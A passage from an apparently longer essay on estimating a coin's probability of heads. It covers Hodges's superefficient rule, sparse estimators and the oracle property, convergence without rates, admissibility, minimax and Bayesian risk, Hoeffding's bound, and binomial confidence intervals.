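Hodges's rule uses the margin from the earlier test for a fair coin, which is almost certain to give the right verdict on any coin after enough tosses. For a fixed p and large n, the rule therefore almost always answers exactly 0.5 if the coin is fair and gives the observed frequency if it is biased. As n grows, the ratio of its risk to the straight rule's goes to 1 at every p except 0.5, where it goes to 0. Statisticians call the rule superefficient at 0.5.

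Suppose instead that someone has 10,000 tosses of a coin with p = 0.6. The margin is 0.1, and the frequency is at or below 0.6 about half the time. When it is, Hodges's rule gives an estimate of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.01. Its risk is therefore about 0.005, which is about 210 times the straight rule's risk of 0.6 × 0.4/10,000, or 0.000024. At p = 0.592, its risk is 0.008, about 330 times the straight rule's.

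More tosses fix the problem for this coin. After 20,000 tosses, the margin is 0.084 and the two rules' risks differ by less than 1%. But Hodges's rule then does badly for coins with p near 0.584. In general, when p is exactly n^(−1/4) above 0.5, Hodges's rule has a risk of about 1/(2√n) and the straight rule about 1/(4n), so the risk of Hodges's rule is about 2√n times as large. The table gives the risk of Hodges's rule as a multiple of the straight rule's.

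| Tosses | Margin | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.5 + margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 210 | 4 | 210 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 1 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.0032 | 1 | 1 | 200,000 |

The limit at a fixed p is found by reading down the column for 0.6 or 0.51 to the bottom, where the ratio is 1. The ratio in the last column grows without limit, but p changes from row to row there, so a limit at a fixed p doesn't show that growth.

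Uniform consistency does not rule out Hodges's rule either. It requires only that the worst-case error go to zero, and the rule's worst-case error does, though more slowly than the straight rule's, at the rate n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

### Le Cam's theorem

Le Cam proved that the values at which an estimator can be superefficient have zero total length, so a p chosen uniformly at random would miss them with probability 1. According to Vovk, Le Cam announced the result in 1952, Jacob Wolfowitz later found that the proof in Le Cam's dissertation was wrong, and Le Cam and Raghu Raj Bahadur each supplied a correct one. Vovk adds that an estimator a computer program can calculate can be superefficient only at numbers a program can also calculate, and there are only countably many of those.

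This theorem limits how much a rule like Hodges's can gain, but it doesn't measure how much the rule loses at other values of p. After 10,000 tosses, Hodges's rule has a higher risk than the straight rule for every p between about 0.505 and 0.61, and for the mirror-image range below 0.5. Together these ranges cover about a fifth of the possible values of p. Le Cam's dissertation also addressed this loss, showing that a superefficient estimator performs poorly in a shrinking neighbourhood of the value it favours. Jaroslav Hájek's local asymptotic minimax theorem later completed this line of work. It scores an estimator at each value by its worst performance nearby, and by that standard superefficiency brings no advantage. Vovk thinks this may now be the dominant approach.

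Vovk also notes that the approach is less convincing if one value really is special, for example if zero means that two treatments have the same effect. The value 0.5 may be special in a similar way, since most coins are very nearly fair. Suppose that some share of coins are exactly fair and the biases of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, Hodges's rule has a lower average risk than the straight rule only if more than about 96% of coins are exactly fair. Even then, the range of results for which it estimates 0.5 is much too wide. A Bayesian who thinks that 99% of coins are exactly fair, and spreads the other 1% evenly, would consider a coin that landed heads 52.1% of the time equally likely to be fair or biased, but Hodges's rule still estimates 0.5 at up to 60% heads.

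### The same fault in variable selection

Half a century later, Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher found Hodges's problem in methods that many statisticians were recommending. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as blood pressure, from a weighted sum of other variables. Researchers often suspect that many of these variables are irrelevant and want a method that sets their weights to exactly zero. In 2001 Jianqing Fan and Runze Li introduced such a method, called SCAD. With a suitable tuning constant, it identifies the zero weights with probability approaching 1, and in the limit it estimates the others as accurately as if the zero weights were known in advance. Fan and Li called this the oracle property.

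Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove that every method that finds the zeros in this way has a worst-case risk that becomes infinitely many times larger than that of least squares, the standard method that sets nothing to zero. The argument is easiest to follow for a coin, with 0.5 in place of the zero weight:

1. Suppose a rule answers exactly 0.5 with probability approaching 1 when the coin is fair.
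2. Consider a coin with p = 0.5 + s/√n, where s is a fixed number. The gap from 0.5 shrinks as fast as the frequency's standard deviation, so even a very long record does not reliably distinguish this coin from a fair one.
3. It follows that anything whose probability goes to zero for the fair coin also goes to zero for this one. The rule therefore still answers 0.5 with probability approaching 1.
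4. Its squared error is then s²/n, which is 4s² times the straight rule's risk of about 1/(4n).
5. We can make s as large as we like. With s = 5 the ratio approaches 100, and with s = 50 it approaches 10,000.

The proof doesn't depend on the margin n^(−1/4), so choosing a different margin cannot fix Hodges's rule. Any rule that is almost sure to estimate exactly 0.5 for a fair coin, given enough tosses, has the same problem near 0.5.

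Leeb and Pötscher also measured the effect in samples of ordinary size. SCAD had done well in Fan and Li's simulation with eight variables, five of which had zero weight. Leeb and Pötscher repeated the simulation but moved the five zero weights gradually away from zero, by amounts proportional to 1/√n. SCAD still did well when the weights were exactly zero or large, but in between it was worse than least squares. At worst, its error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and about three times with 960. With the tuning constants that Fan and Li had used, which do not guarantee the oracle property, the worst ratio was also about two but did not grow with the sample size.

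These factors are far smaller than the 210 for Hodges's coin, and a researcher with good reason to think that most weights are exactly zero might accept them. Leeb and Pötscher agree that pulling estimates towards zero usually helps when there are many variables and few observations. They object to justifying it by the oracle property, and repeat Hájek's 1971 warning that a non-uniform limit may have features "not even approximately true for any finite n". *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) defends the property and shows how to modify ordinary estimators, such as least squares, so that they have it. Leeb and Pötscher's theorem applies to any of these modified estimators that identify the zero weights with probability approaching 1.

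### Convergence with no rate

Hodges's rule has a known but slow worst-case rate of convergence, while some consistent rules have none. Suppose a source has infinitely many possible categories, and we use the straight rule, which estimates the probability of each category by its observed frequency. We measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of any set of categories, which runs from 0 to 1. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer 2020) gives a bound on the expected distance that goes to zero for every source, so the straight rule always converges.

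But for any n, consider a source with n² equally likely categories. A sample of n observations contains at most n of them, and their true probabilities add up to at most n/n², or 1/n. The straight rule gives these categories a total probability of 1, so its distance from the true distribution is at least 1 − 1/n. After 1,000 observations of a source with a million categories, the distance is at least 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. After 100 million observations of the same source, it is only about 0.04, but for a source with 10^16 categories it is still nearly 1. No estimator has a sample size that works for every source.

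In this example the bad source changes with n. As Antos and Lugosi point out about similar results, such an example does not describe how the error falls for any single source, so each source could still have a fast rate of its own. A different construction rules this out. Suppose we divide the categories into groups, give the first group a total probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and spread each group's probability evenly over its members. Until the number of observations is comparable with the number of categories in a group, the sample misses nearly all of that group, and the error is at least close to the group's total probability. By choosing large enough groups, we can make the error for this one fixed source fall as slowly as we like.

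Convergence can also be slow for less contrived sources. If category j has a probability proportional to 1/(j(ln j)²), starting at j = 2, the categories missing from a sample of a million have a combined probability of about 5%. After a trillion observations, it is still about 2%. The straight rule assigns probability zero to every missing category.

Luc Devroye had proved the corresponding result for classifiers, which predict a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", from a description. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the source. A classifier is universally consistent if its error rate approaches the Bayes risk for every source, and Charles Stone showed in 1977 that such classifiers exist. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that none of them has a rate of convergence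 that holds for every source. For any classifier and any sequence of positive numbers that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a single source for which the classifier's error rate exceeds the Bayes risk by more than the nth number at infinitely many sample sizes n.

A simpler theorem in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) allows the source to depend on the sample size n. For any classifier and any n, there is a source with a Bayes risk of zero on which the classifier does little better than random guessing. For example, suppose a fair coin toss has permanently labelled each of a million equally likely items. After 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier has seen at most 0.1% of the items and can only guess the rest, so its error rate, averaged over the possible labellings, is at least 49.95%. After ten million examples, a classifier that memorises labels would have an error rate of about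 0.00002. It is consistent for any finite number of items, but someone who doesn't know that number cannot say when its answers become reliable. *Statistical Learning Theory* concludes that without assumptions about the source, "there is no way we could specify what 'eventually' really means".

Assumptions about the source of the data can restore a guarantee on how fast a rule learns. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) identifies exactly which collections of possible labelling rules make arbitrarily slow learning unavoidable. For example, if a coin has a fixed chance of heads, the straight rule's risk after n tosses is at most 1/(4n).

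Without restrictions on the possible outcomes, even consistency can be impossible. Devroye and Györfi (2002) report a theorem for distributions over the real numbers, which can't be put in a list. For any method of estimating such distributions, there is one from which its estimates always stay more than 1/4 away in total variation.

### Limits as approximations

Geyer, who mocked the limit with the estimator that returns 42, also writes that asymptotics often works, and he has used it throughout his career. *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* reasonably proposes reconciling the two attitudes by treating a limit as a model of the finite sample. Like any model, it keeps the features that we hope are important and drops the rest. The user then has to judge whether the model is accurate enough at their sample size.

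The expansion of the add-constant rule's risk in powers of 1/n is a good model in this sense. For the Laplace rule and a fair coin, its first two terms are 0.25/n − 1/n². After ten tosses these give 0.0150, against an exact risk of 0.0174. After a hundred they give 0.00240, which is right to about one part in a thousand. The expansion also shows when the first term alone is misleading. For the confident but wrong Beta(90,10) prior, the second term is larger than the first until about 71,000 tosses, so the first term alone is unreliable until there are many more tosses than that. The exact formula would have shown the same thing here, but for most statistical problems no exact formula is known.

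Limits also reveal rules that are bad at every sample size. Le Cam describes an example due to Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, in which someone measures each of many objects twice with the same instrument to estimate the variance of its errors. The objects have different unknown sizes, and maximum likelihood estimates all of them along with the variance. Its variance estimate is the average of (first measurement − second measurement)²/4, which converges to half the true variance. The limit shows that the method causes the low estimate, which could be mistaken for bad luck when there are only a few objects, and that doubling the estimate corrects it.

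Limiting performance can be a poor guide to which of two sensible rules is better in finite samples. Le Cam gives an example from drug testing, in which the probability that a rat responds to a dose rises along an S-shaped curve of known steepness and unknown position. Large-sample expansions that correct for bias suggest that maximum likelihood is the best way to estimate the position. Joseph Berkson tried a cruder method based on least squares, with ten rats at each dose. Relative to a standard large-sample benchmark of 1, the risks at three possible positions of the curve were 1.06, 1.10 and 1.27 for maximum likelihood and 0.92, 0.96 and 0.91 for Berkson's method. The terms the expansions neglect, or the bias they correct away, were large enough to reverse the ranking.

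Whether a rule is consistent also depends on how we imagine the experiment growing. Berkson's method is consistent if we keep a few doses and add ever more rats at each, but not if we add ever more doses with a limited number of rats at each. Maximum likelihood is consistent in both cases. Someone with thirty rats has to decide which case their experiment most resembles, much as someone with 1,000 observations and 10,000 categories had to decide whether to hold the number of categories fixed.

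Uniform convergence is one reason to trust a limit as an approximation at a particular n, provided that the quantity the user cares about is the one that converges uniformly. The estimates from Hodges's rule converge uniformly, but the ratio of its risk to the straight rule's does not, and a user choosing between the two rules needs that ratio.

Another kind is an explicit error bound. Chebyshev's inequality gives one for the coin before the first toss. For infinitely many categories no bound is possible in advance, but Cohen and colleagues derive one that anyone can calculate from the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance is at most

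(sum of the square roots of the observed frequencies)/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose 10,000 observations fall evenly into 100 categories. The first term is 10/100, the second is 0.04 for δ = 0.05, and the bound is 0.14. If 1,000 observations are all different, the first term alone is 1, so the bound cannot rule out that the estimate is worthless. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other combination of an estimator and a bound improves on this one by more than a constant factor.

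Statisticians can sometimes check the normal approximation directly on the data. Geyer shows that maximum-likelihood estimates behave as the standard theory predicts whenever the log-likelihood is close to a parabola of fixed curvature, whatever the sample size. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the log-likelihood at p = 0.51 is 2.0004 below its peak, compared with 2 for the parabola. After no heads in ten tosses, the log-likelihood is highest at p = 0 and falls from there, with no rounded peak, so the normal approximation fails.

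Geyer mainly recommends simulation. In one example, the standard theory was slightly off for genetic data on 500 related individuals, and simulation corrected it. With 2,000 individuals, simulation could not improve on the theory.

But a simulation covers only the true values we choose. Suppose a user of Hodges's rule tosses a coin with p = 0.59 ten thousand times. The rule will very probably estimate p as 0.5. If the user then checks the rule's accuracy by simulating fair coins, it will look perfect. Fan and Li's original simulation had a similar weakness, since it used a single set of true weights that happened to favour SCAD. Geyer notes that we can simulate a wider range of values. For a coin, we can calculate the exact risk for every p on a grid, and for 10,000 tosses, steps of 0.01 are small enough to show the peak near 0.59.

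## Choosing a rule by its finite-sample performance

Someone with a hundred tosses can compare rules by their risk at n = 100 for every p, without considering a limit. No rule has the lowest risk at every p. The rule that always answers 0.3 has zero risk if p is 0.3, and the same holds for any other fixed answer, so such a rule would need zero risk at every p, which is impossible. Mackey, Kumar and Zhang (2015), in lecture notes for *STATS 300A*, describe two ways to choose a rule despite this. One is to look for the best rule within a restricted class, such as the unbiased rules. The straight rule is the best unbiased rule because it is the only one that depends only on the count of heads, but biased rules are often closer to the truth. The other way is to choose the rule with the lowest maximum or average risk across all p, or to minimise some other single summary of risk.

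### Rules that another rule beats everywhere

Before choosing a number to minimise, we can discard any inadmissible rule, meaning one for which some other rule has a risk at least as low for every p and lower for some p. *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* (Skibinsky and Rukhin, 1989) gives an example, a rule that estimates p as 1/4, 1/3, 2/3 or 3/4 after zero, one, two or three heads in three tosses. Changing these estimates to 0.24, 0.34, 0.66 and 0.76 lowers the squared-error risk for every p from 0 to 1, by 0.0049 at p = 0 and by less than 0.0001 near p = 0.28.

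Every add-constant rule with positive pseudo-counts is admissible. If another rule had a risk no higher for any p and lower for some p, its risk would be lower over a whole interval of values of p, because risk changes smoothly with p. The Beta prior gives that interval positive probability, so the other rule would have a lower average risk under the prior. But the add-constant estimate is the posterior mean, which minimizes average squared error under that prior, so no such rule exists.

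The straight rule does not come from a proper prior, so proving it admissible takes a different argument. A worked solution in the University of Jena's *Mathematical Statistics, Winter semester 2021/22* shows that it too is admissible under squared error. A 1971 theorem of Johnson's, which Skibinsky and Rukhin restate, gives some idea of why. Every admissible rule gives an estimate of 0 up to some number of heads, an estimate of 1 from some higher number onwards, and the Bayesian estimate for some prior in between. The straight rule gives 0 after no heads and 1 after all heads. In between, it gives the same estimate as a flat prior would after discarding one head and one tail, because (k−1+1)/(n−2+2) = k/n.

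The theorem also implies that an admissible rule never lowers its estimate when the number of heads goes up. This excludes the backwards rule, which coherence allowed. The theorem also excludes Hodges's rule at n = 100, because no Bayesian estimates 0.5 for every count from 19 to 81 and follows the observed frequency outside that range.

The million-trial rule is admissible at every sample size. While it answers 0.9, its risk is zero at p = 0.9, and any rule that matches that risk must give the same answers. Afterwards it is the straight rule, which is also admissible. Requiring admissibility therefore excludes some bad rules but not this one, which is among the worst.

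### The smallest worst case

Abraham Wald treated estimation as a game against nature, in which the statistician picks a rule and nature picks the truth. A cautious statistician picks the minimax rule, the one with the smallest worst-case risk.

For a coin and squared error, the formula for the risk of an add-constant rule leads straight to it. Put half of the total pseudo-count t on each side. The numerator of the risk is then np(1−p) + t²(1/2 − p)², and since (1/2 − p)² equals 1/4 − p(1−p), the risk is

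[(n − t²) · p(1−p) + t²/4]/(n+t)².

If t = √n, the part that contains p disappears. The rule adds √n/2 heads and √n/2 tails, and for every coin its risk is

1/(4(√n + 1)²).

Hoff (2013) proves in *Minimax estimation* that no rule has a smaller worst-case risk than this one. A rule that did would have a lower risk at every p, and so a lower average risk under the Beta prior with a = b = √n/2. That is impossible, because this rule has the lowest possible average risk under that prior.

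With 100 tosses, the minimax rule adds five heads and five tails to the observed counts, and its risk is 0.00207 for every p. The straight rule's risk is 0.0025 at p = 0.5, its maximum, but 0.0009 at p = 0.1 and 0.0001 at p = 0.01. The minimax rule's risk is therefore 17% lower than the straight rule's for a fair coin but 21 times as high at p = 0.01.

| Tosses | Heads and tails added | Minimax risk | Straight rule's worst risk | Minimax rule is better for p between |
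|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 each | 0.0144 | 0.0250 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| 100 | 5 each | 0.00207 | 0.00250 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 50 each | 0.0000245 | 0.0000250 | 0.43 and 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 each | 0.0000002495 | 0.0000002500 | 0.478 and 0.522 |

As n grows, the range of p in which the minimax rule is better shrinks towards 0.5. Outside that range its disadvantage persists, because its pseudo-counts grow with n. At p = 0.1 its risk is 2.3 times the straight rule's after 100 tosses, and the ratio rises towards 2.8. So although the minimax rule is consistent for every p, in large samples of this coin it needs nearly three times as many tosses as the straight rule to achieve the same risk. It also corresponds to a different prior at each sample size, so someone who plans 100 tosses and then decides to make 200 has to change priors.

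The usual complaint against the minimax criterion is that it is too pessimistic. Shang writes that the true value is rarely the worst case in practice, and lists reports of the problem from fields as different as quantum physics and economics. The minimax rule for a coin is designed only to reduce the risk near p = 0.5, where the straight rule's risk is highest, however much this raises the risk elsewhere, as long as the maximum stays down.

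The worst case also depends on which values of p we think possible. *An elementary approach for minimax estimation of Bernoulli proportion* (2020) sets up the problem for a single toss when p cannot exceed some limit. If the limit is 0.1, the minimax estimates are 0.049 after a tail and 0.1 after a head, with a worst-case risk of 0.0024. The unrestricted minimax rule gives 0.25 and 0.75, with a risk of 0.0625.

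The loss function matters even more. Suppose we divide the squared error by p(1−p), so that an error of a given size counts more when p is near 0 or 1. The straight rule's risk is then exactly 1/n for every coin, and Hoff notes that this makes it minimax. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) adds that under this loss every add-constant rule with fixed positive pseudo-counts a and b has infinite worst-case risk. This is because the rule's estimate is never below a/(n+a+b), while the divisor goes to zero as p approaches 0. For 100 tosses and p = 0.0001, the Laplace rule's risk is 0.97 and the straight rule's is 0.01.

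For small errors, the KL divergence is close to half of this weighted loss, but the two favour different rules because the KL divergence is infinite when a rule gives probability zero to something possible. *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) finds that for a single toss, the minimax rule under KL divergence has a = b = 1/3. If the toss lands heads, the minimax estimate of p is 0.75 under squared error, 0.8 under KL divergence and 1 under the weighted loss.

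### The smallest average

A prior supplies the weights needed to average the risk over all coins, instead of looking only at the worst. Given a prior, the posterior mean minimises both the average squared-error risk and the average KL divergence, so a Bayesian does not have to choose between those two losses.

The table gives the average risk after ten tosses when coins really do follow each of three distributions.

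| Rule | Flat | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 0.0167 | 0.0125 | 0.0248 |
| KT rule | 0.0145 | 0.0114 | 0.0205 |
| Laplace rule | 0.0139 | 0.0122 | 0.0173 |
| Minimax rule | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Add-constant, a=b=50 | 0.0690 | 0.1034 | 0.0023 |

In each column, the rule derived from that prior necessarily has the lowest figure, so choosing a rule by its average risk amounts to choosing a prior. Using the Laplace rule when the KT rule's prior is right gives an average risk 7% above the minimum, while adding fifty heads and fifty tails when the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives five times the minimum.

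Average risk also counts against the million-trial rule. After 1,000 tosses, its risk averaged over values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.243, more than a thousand times the Laplace rule's. Only a very odd prior, with nearly all its weight close to 0.9, could favour it. The rule also does badly in the worst case, with a risk of 0.81 if p is 0.

### Guarantees at a stated sample size

A user may care less about expected loss than about the chance of a bad miss. Chebyshev's inequality gave a bound on that chance, but a wasteful one, because it uses only the variance. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, makes better use of the fact that each toss scores between 0 and 1:

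P(|f − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ne²).

The proof has three steps.

1. Pick any s > 0. The frequency f exceeds p by e or more exactly when exp(s(k − np)) is at least exp(sne). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level.
2. The tosses are independent, so the average of exp(s(k − np)) is a product with one factor per toss. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − sne).
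3. This is smallest at s = 4e, where it equals exp(−2ne²). The same bound holds for misses on the other side, which gives the factor of 2.

Hoeffding's bound guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence when n is at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 tosses. Chebyshev's inequality requires 2,000. The gap widens at higher confidence levels. At 99.9%, Hoeffding's bound requires 1,521 tosses and Chebyshev's requires 100,000.

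This guarantee excludes the million-trial rule, which is certain to be wrong by 0.4 after 738 tosses of a fair coin. It does not distinguish the straight rule from the Laplace rule, whose estimate differs from k/n by at most 0.0014 after 738 tosses. Because the guarantee must hold for every p, it requires far more tosses than some coins need. If p = 0.01, the frequency has a 98.8% probability of being within 0.05 of p after seventeen tosses. For that coin, though, an error of 0.05 is five times p.

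After the tosses, we can express the estimate's uncertainty with the textbook 95% confidence interval, f ± 1.96√(f(1−f)/n). For any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, the chance that this interval contains p converges to 95% as n grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the actual chance, called the coverage, in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, and found that small changes in n or p can change it sharply. For a fair coin, the coverage is 0.951 with 17 tosses, 0.904 with 18 and still only 0.919 with 40. With 100 tosses, it is 0.952 if p is 0.106 and 0.911 if p is 0.107.

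Their most extreme case is a defect rate of 0.005, where the coverage rises slowly to 0.945 at 591 trials and drops to 0.792 at 592. It drops because the number of defects must be a whole number. After exactly one defect, the interval's upper end is 0.00501 with 591 trials and 0.004997 with 592, so the extra trial makes the interval miss the true rate. Exactly one defect occurs with probability 0.153. The coverage then climbs to 0.948 at 953 trials and falls to 0.852 at 954.

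Textbooks warn readers to use the interval only when, for example, np and n(1−p) are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that such conditions don't help much. Forty tosses of a fair coin satisfy them easily. Even as n grows without limit, the worst coverage among coins with at least ten expected heads and ten expected tails is at most 0.926.

An exact interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution itself. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 version contains every p that gives a probability above 2.5% both to a count at least as high as the observed one and to a count at least as low. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p and n, but often much higher, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval or the one based on Jeffreys's prior, which cuts 2.5% off each end of the KT rule's posterior.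 For larger samples, they prefer Alan Agresti and Brent Coull's interval, which at 95% confidence amounts to adding two heads and two tails to the record and then applying the textbook formula.

| 95% interval | 7 heads in 10 | 10 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0.416 to 0.984 | 1 only |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.348 to 0.933 | 0.692 to 1 |
| Jeffreys | 0.394 to 0.907 | 0.783 to 1 |
| Two heads and two tails added | 0.392 to 0.894 | 0.674 to 1 |

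Pseudo-counts can therefore be justified without appealing to prior belief, because they bring the interval's actual coverage close to its stated level. But coverage describes how a method performs over many samples, and a gambler can't work out from an interval of 0.394 to 0.907 how much to pay for a ticket on the next toss.

### Ten successes in ten trials

The rules' estimates differ most visibly when every trial succeeds. After ten successes in ten trials, the straight rule estimates the probability of another success as 1, the KT rule as 10.5/11, or 0.955, the Laplace rule as 11/12, or 0.917, and the minimax rule for squared error as 0.880. Of the first three, the straight rule is closest to the true probability p if p is above 0.977, the KT rule if p is between 0.936 and 0.977, and the Laplace rule if p is lower. All four estimates lie inside the exact interval from 0.692 to 1, so ten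 trials are not enough to show which is closest to p.

Martin and colleagues want an answer that does not require a prior, so they start by giving each possible p a degree of possibility. For a given p, they score each record that ten trials could produce by dividing its probability under p by its highest probability under any value of p. The possibility of p is the probability, if p were true, of a record that scores no higher than the actual one. This is a p-value. After ten successes, every p above about 0.963 has possibility 1, p = 0.9 has about 0.42, and the values with a possibility above 0.05 run from 0.733 to 1.

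Next they turn these degrees into an estimate. For a proposed estimate and a possibility level between 0 and 1, they find the largest squared error among all the p whose possibility exceeds that level. They average this error over all levels and choose the estimate that makes the average smallest. For ten successes the result is about 0.939, between the Laplace and KT answers. Their graph shows the same ordering for every run of successes up to 30 except two successes in two trials, where their estimate equals the Laplace rule's 0.75.

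For any p and n, the method has at most a 5% probability of assigning the true p a possibility of 0.05 or less. This finite-sample guarantee concerns the degrees of possibility, however, and Martin and colleagues do not show that the estimate has a lower risk than its rivals. They acknowledge that the numerical differences are small and defend the method on foundational grounds, arguing that people without prior information should not have to invent any.

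Their method still involves choices. It uses squared error and ranks records by relative likelihood, although they say other rankings are possible. The degrees of possibility also depend on records that could have occurred but did not, so two people with the same record may get different answers if they had planned their trials differently. Martin and colleagues accept this in exchange for reliability.

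### Has the arbitrariness only moved?

Carnap objected that convergence allows too many rules. A convergentist can reply that finite-sample criteria allow as many, one for each loss function, prior or range of possible coins. After ten successes in ten tosses, the flat prior gives an estimate of 0.917 and Jeffreys's prior gives 0.955. Minimizing the worst-case expected loss gives 0.880 or 1, depending on the loss function.

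Changing the loss can have the same effect as changing the prior, so someone who claims to have no prior may have introduced one through the loss. Average risk multiplies the loss by the prior, so dividing the squared error by p(1−p) is equivalent to dividing the prior by p(1−p). A flat prior with the weighted loss therefore leads to the straight rule, just as plain squared error does with the improper prior a=b=0.

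People can state these choices and argue about them. A loss function specifies how bad each error is. A gambler who bets all their money on each race has reason to use log loss, and a polling firm that reports percentages has reason to use squared error. A prior or a range of possible values is a claim about the source, and records of similar sources can be evidence for or against it. An engineer whose past production lines had defect rates below 1% has evidence against a flat prior, and against a minimax rule designed mainly to limit errors at rates near 50%.

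A defender of the million-trial rule can truthfully say that it converges. But to defend it by average risk, they must claim that p is almost certainly very close to 0.9, and 20,000 successes in 100,000 trials would be strong evidence against that claim. To defend it by worst-case risk, they would have to rule out most other values of p in advance.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Hoeffding's bound, the risk formulas and the exact intervals all assume independent trials with a fixed chance. Nobody can use that assumption to answer Hume, as Reichenbach saw. Only a user who accepts it learns from these results how far off an estimate is likely to be after 738 tosses.

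The criteria also don't always lead people with the same information to the same estimate. Suppose two people know only that a new device has worked in all ten of its trials. One uses the Laplace rule, which makes 11 to 1 the fair odds on an eleventh success. The other uses the KT rule, which makes the fair odds 21 to 1. Someone offers them a bet that wins $15 if the device fails next time and loses $1 if it works. The first should accept and the second should refuse, and they can't tell from the ten trials which of them is mistaken.
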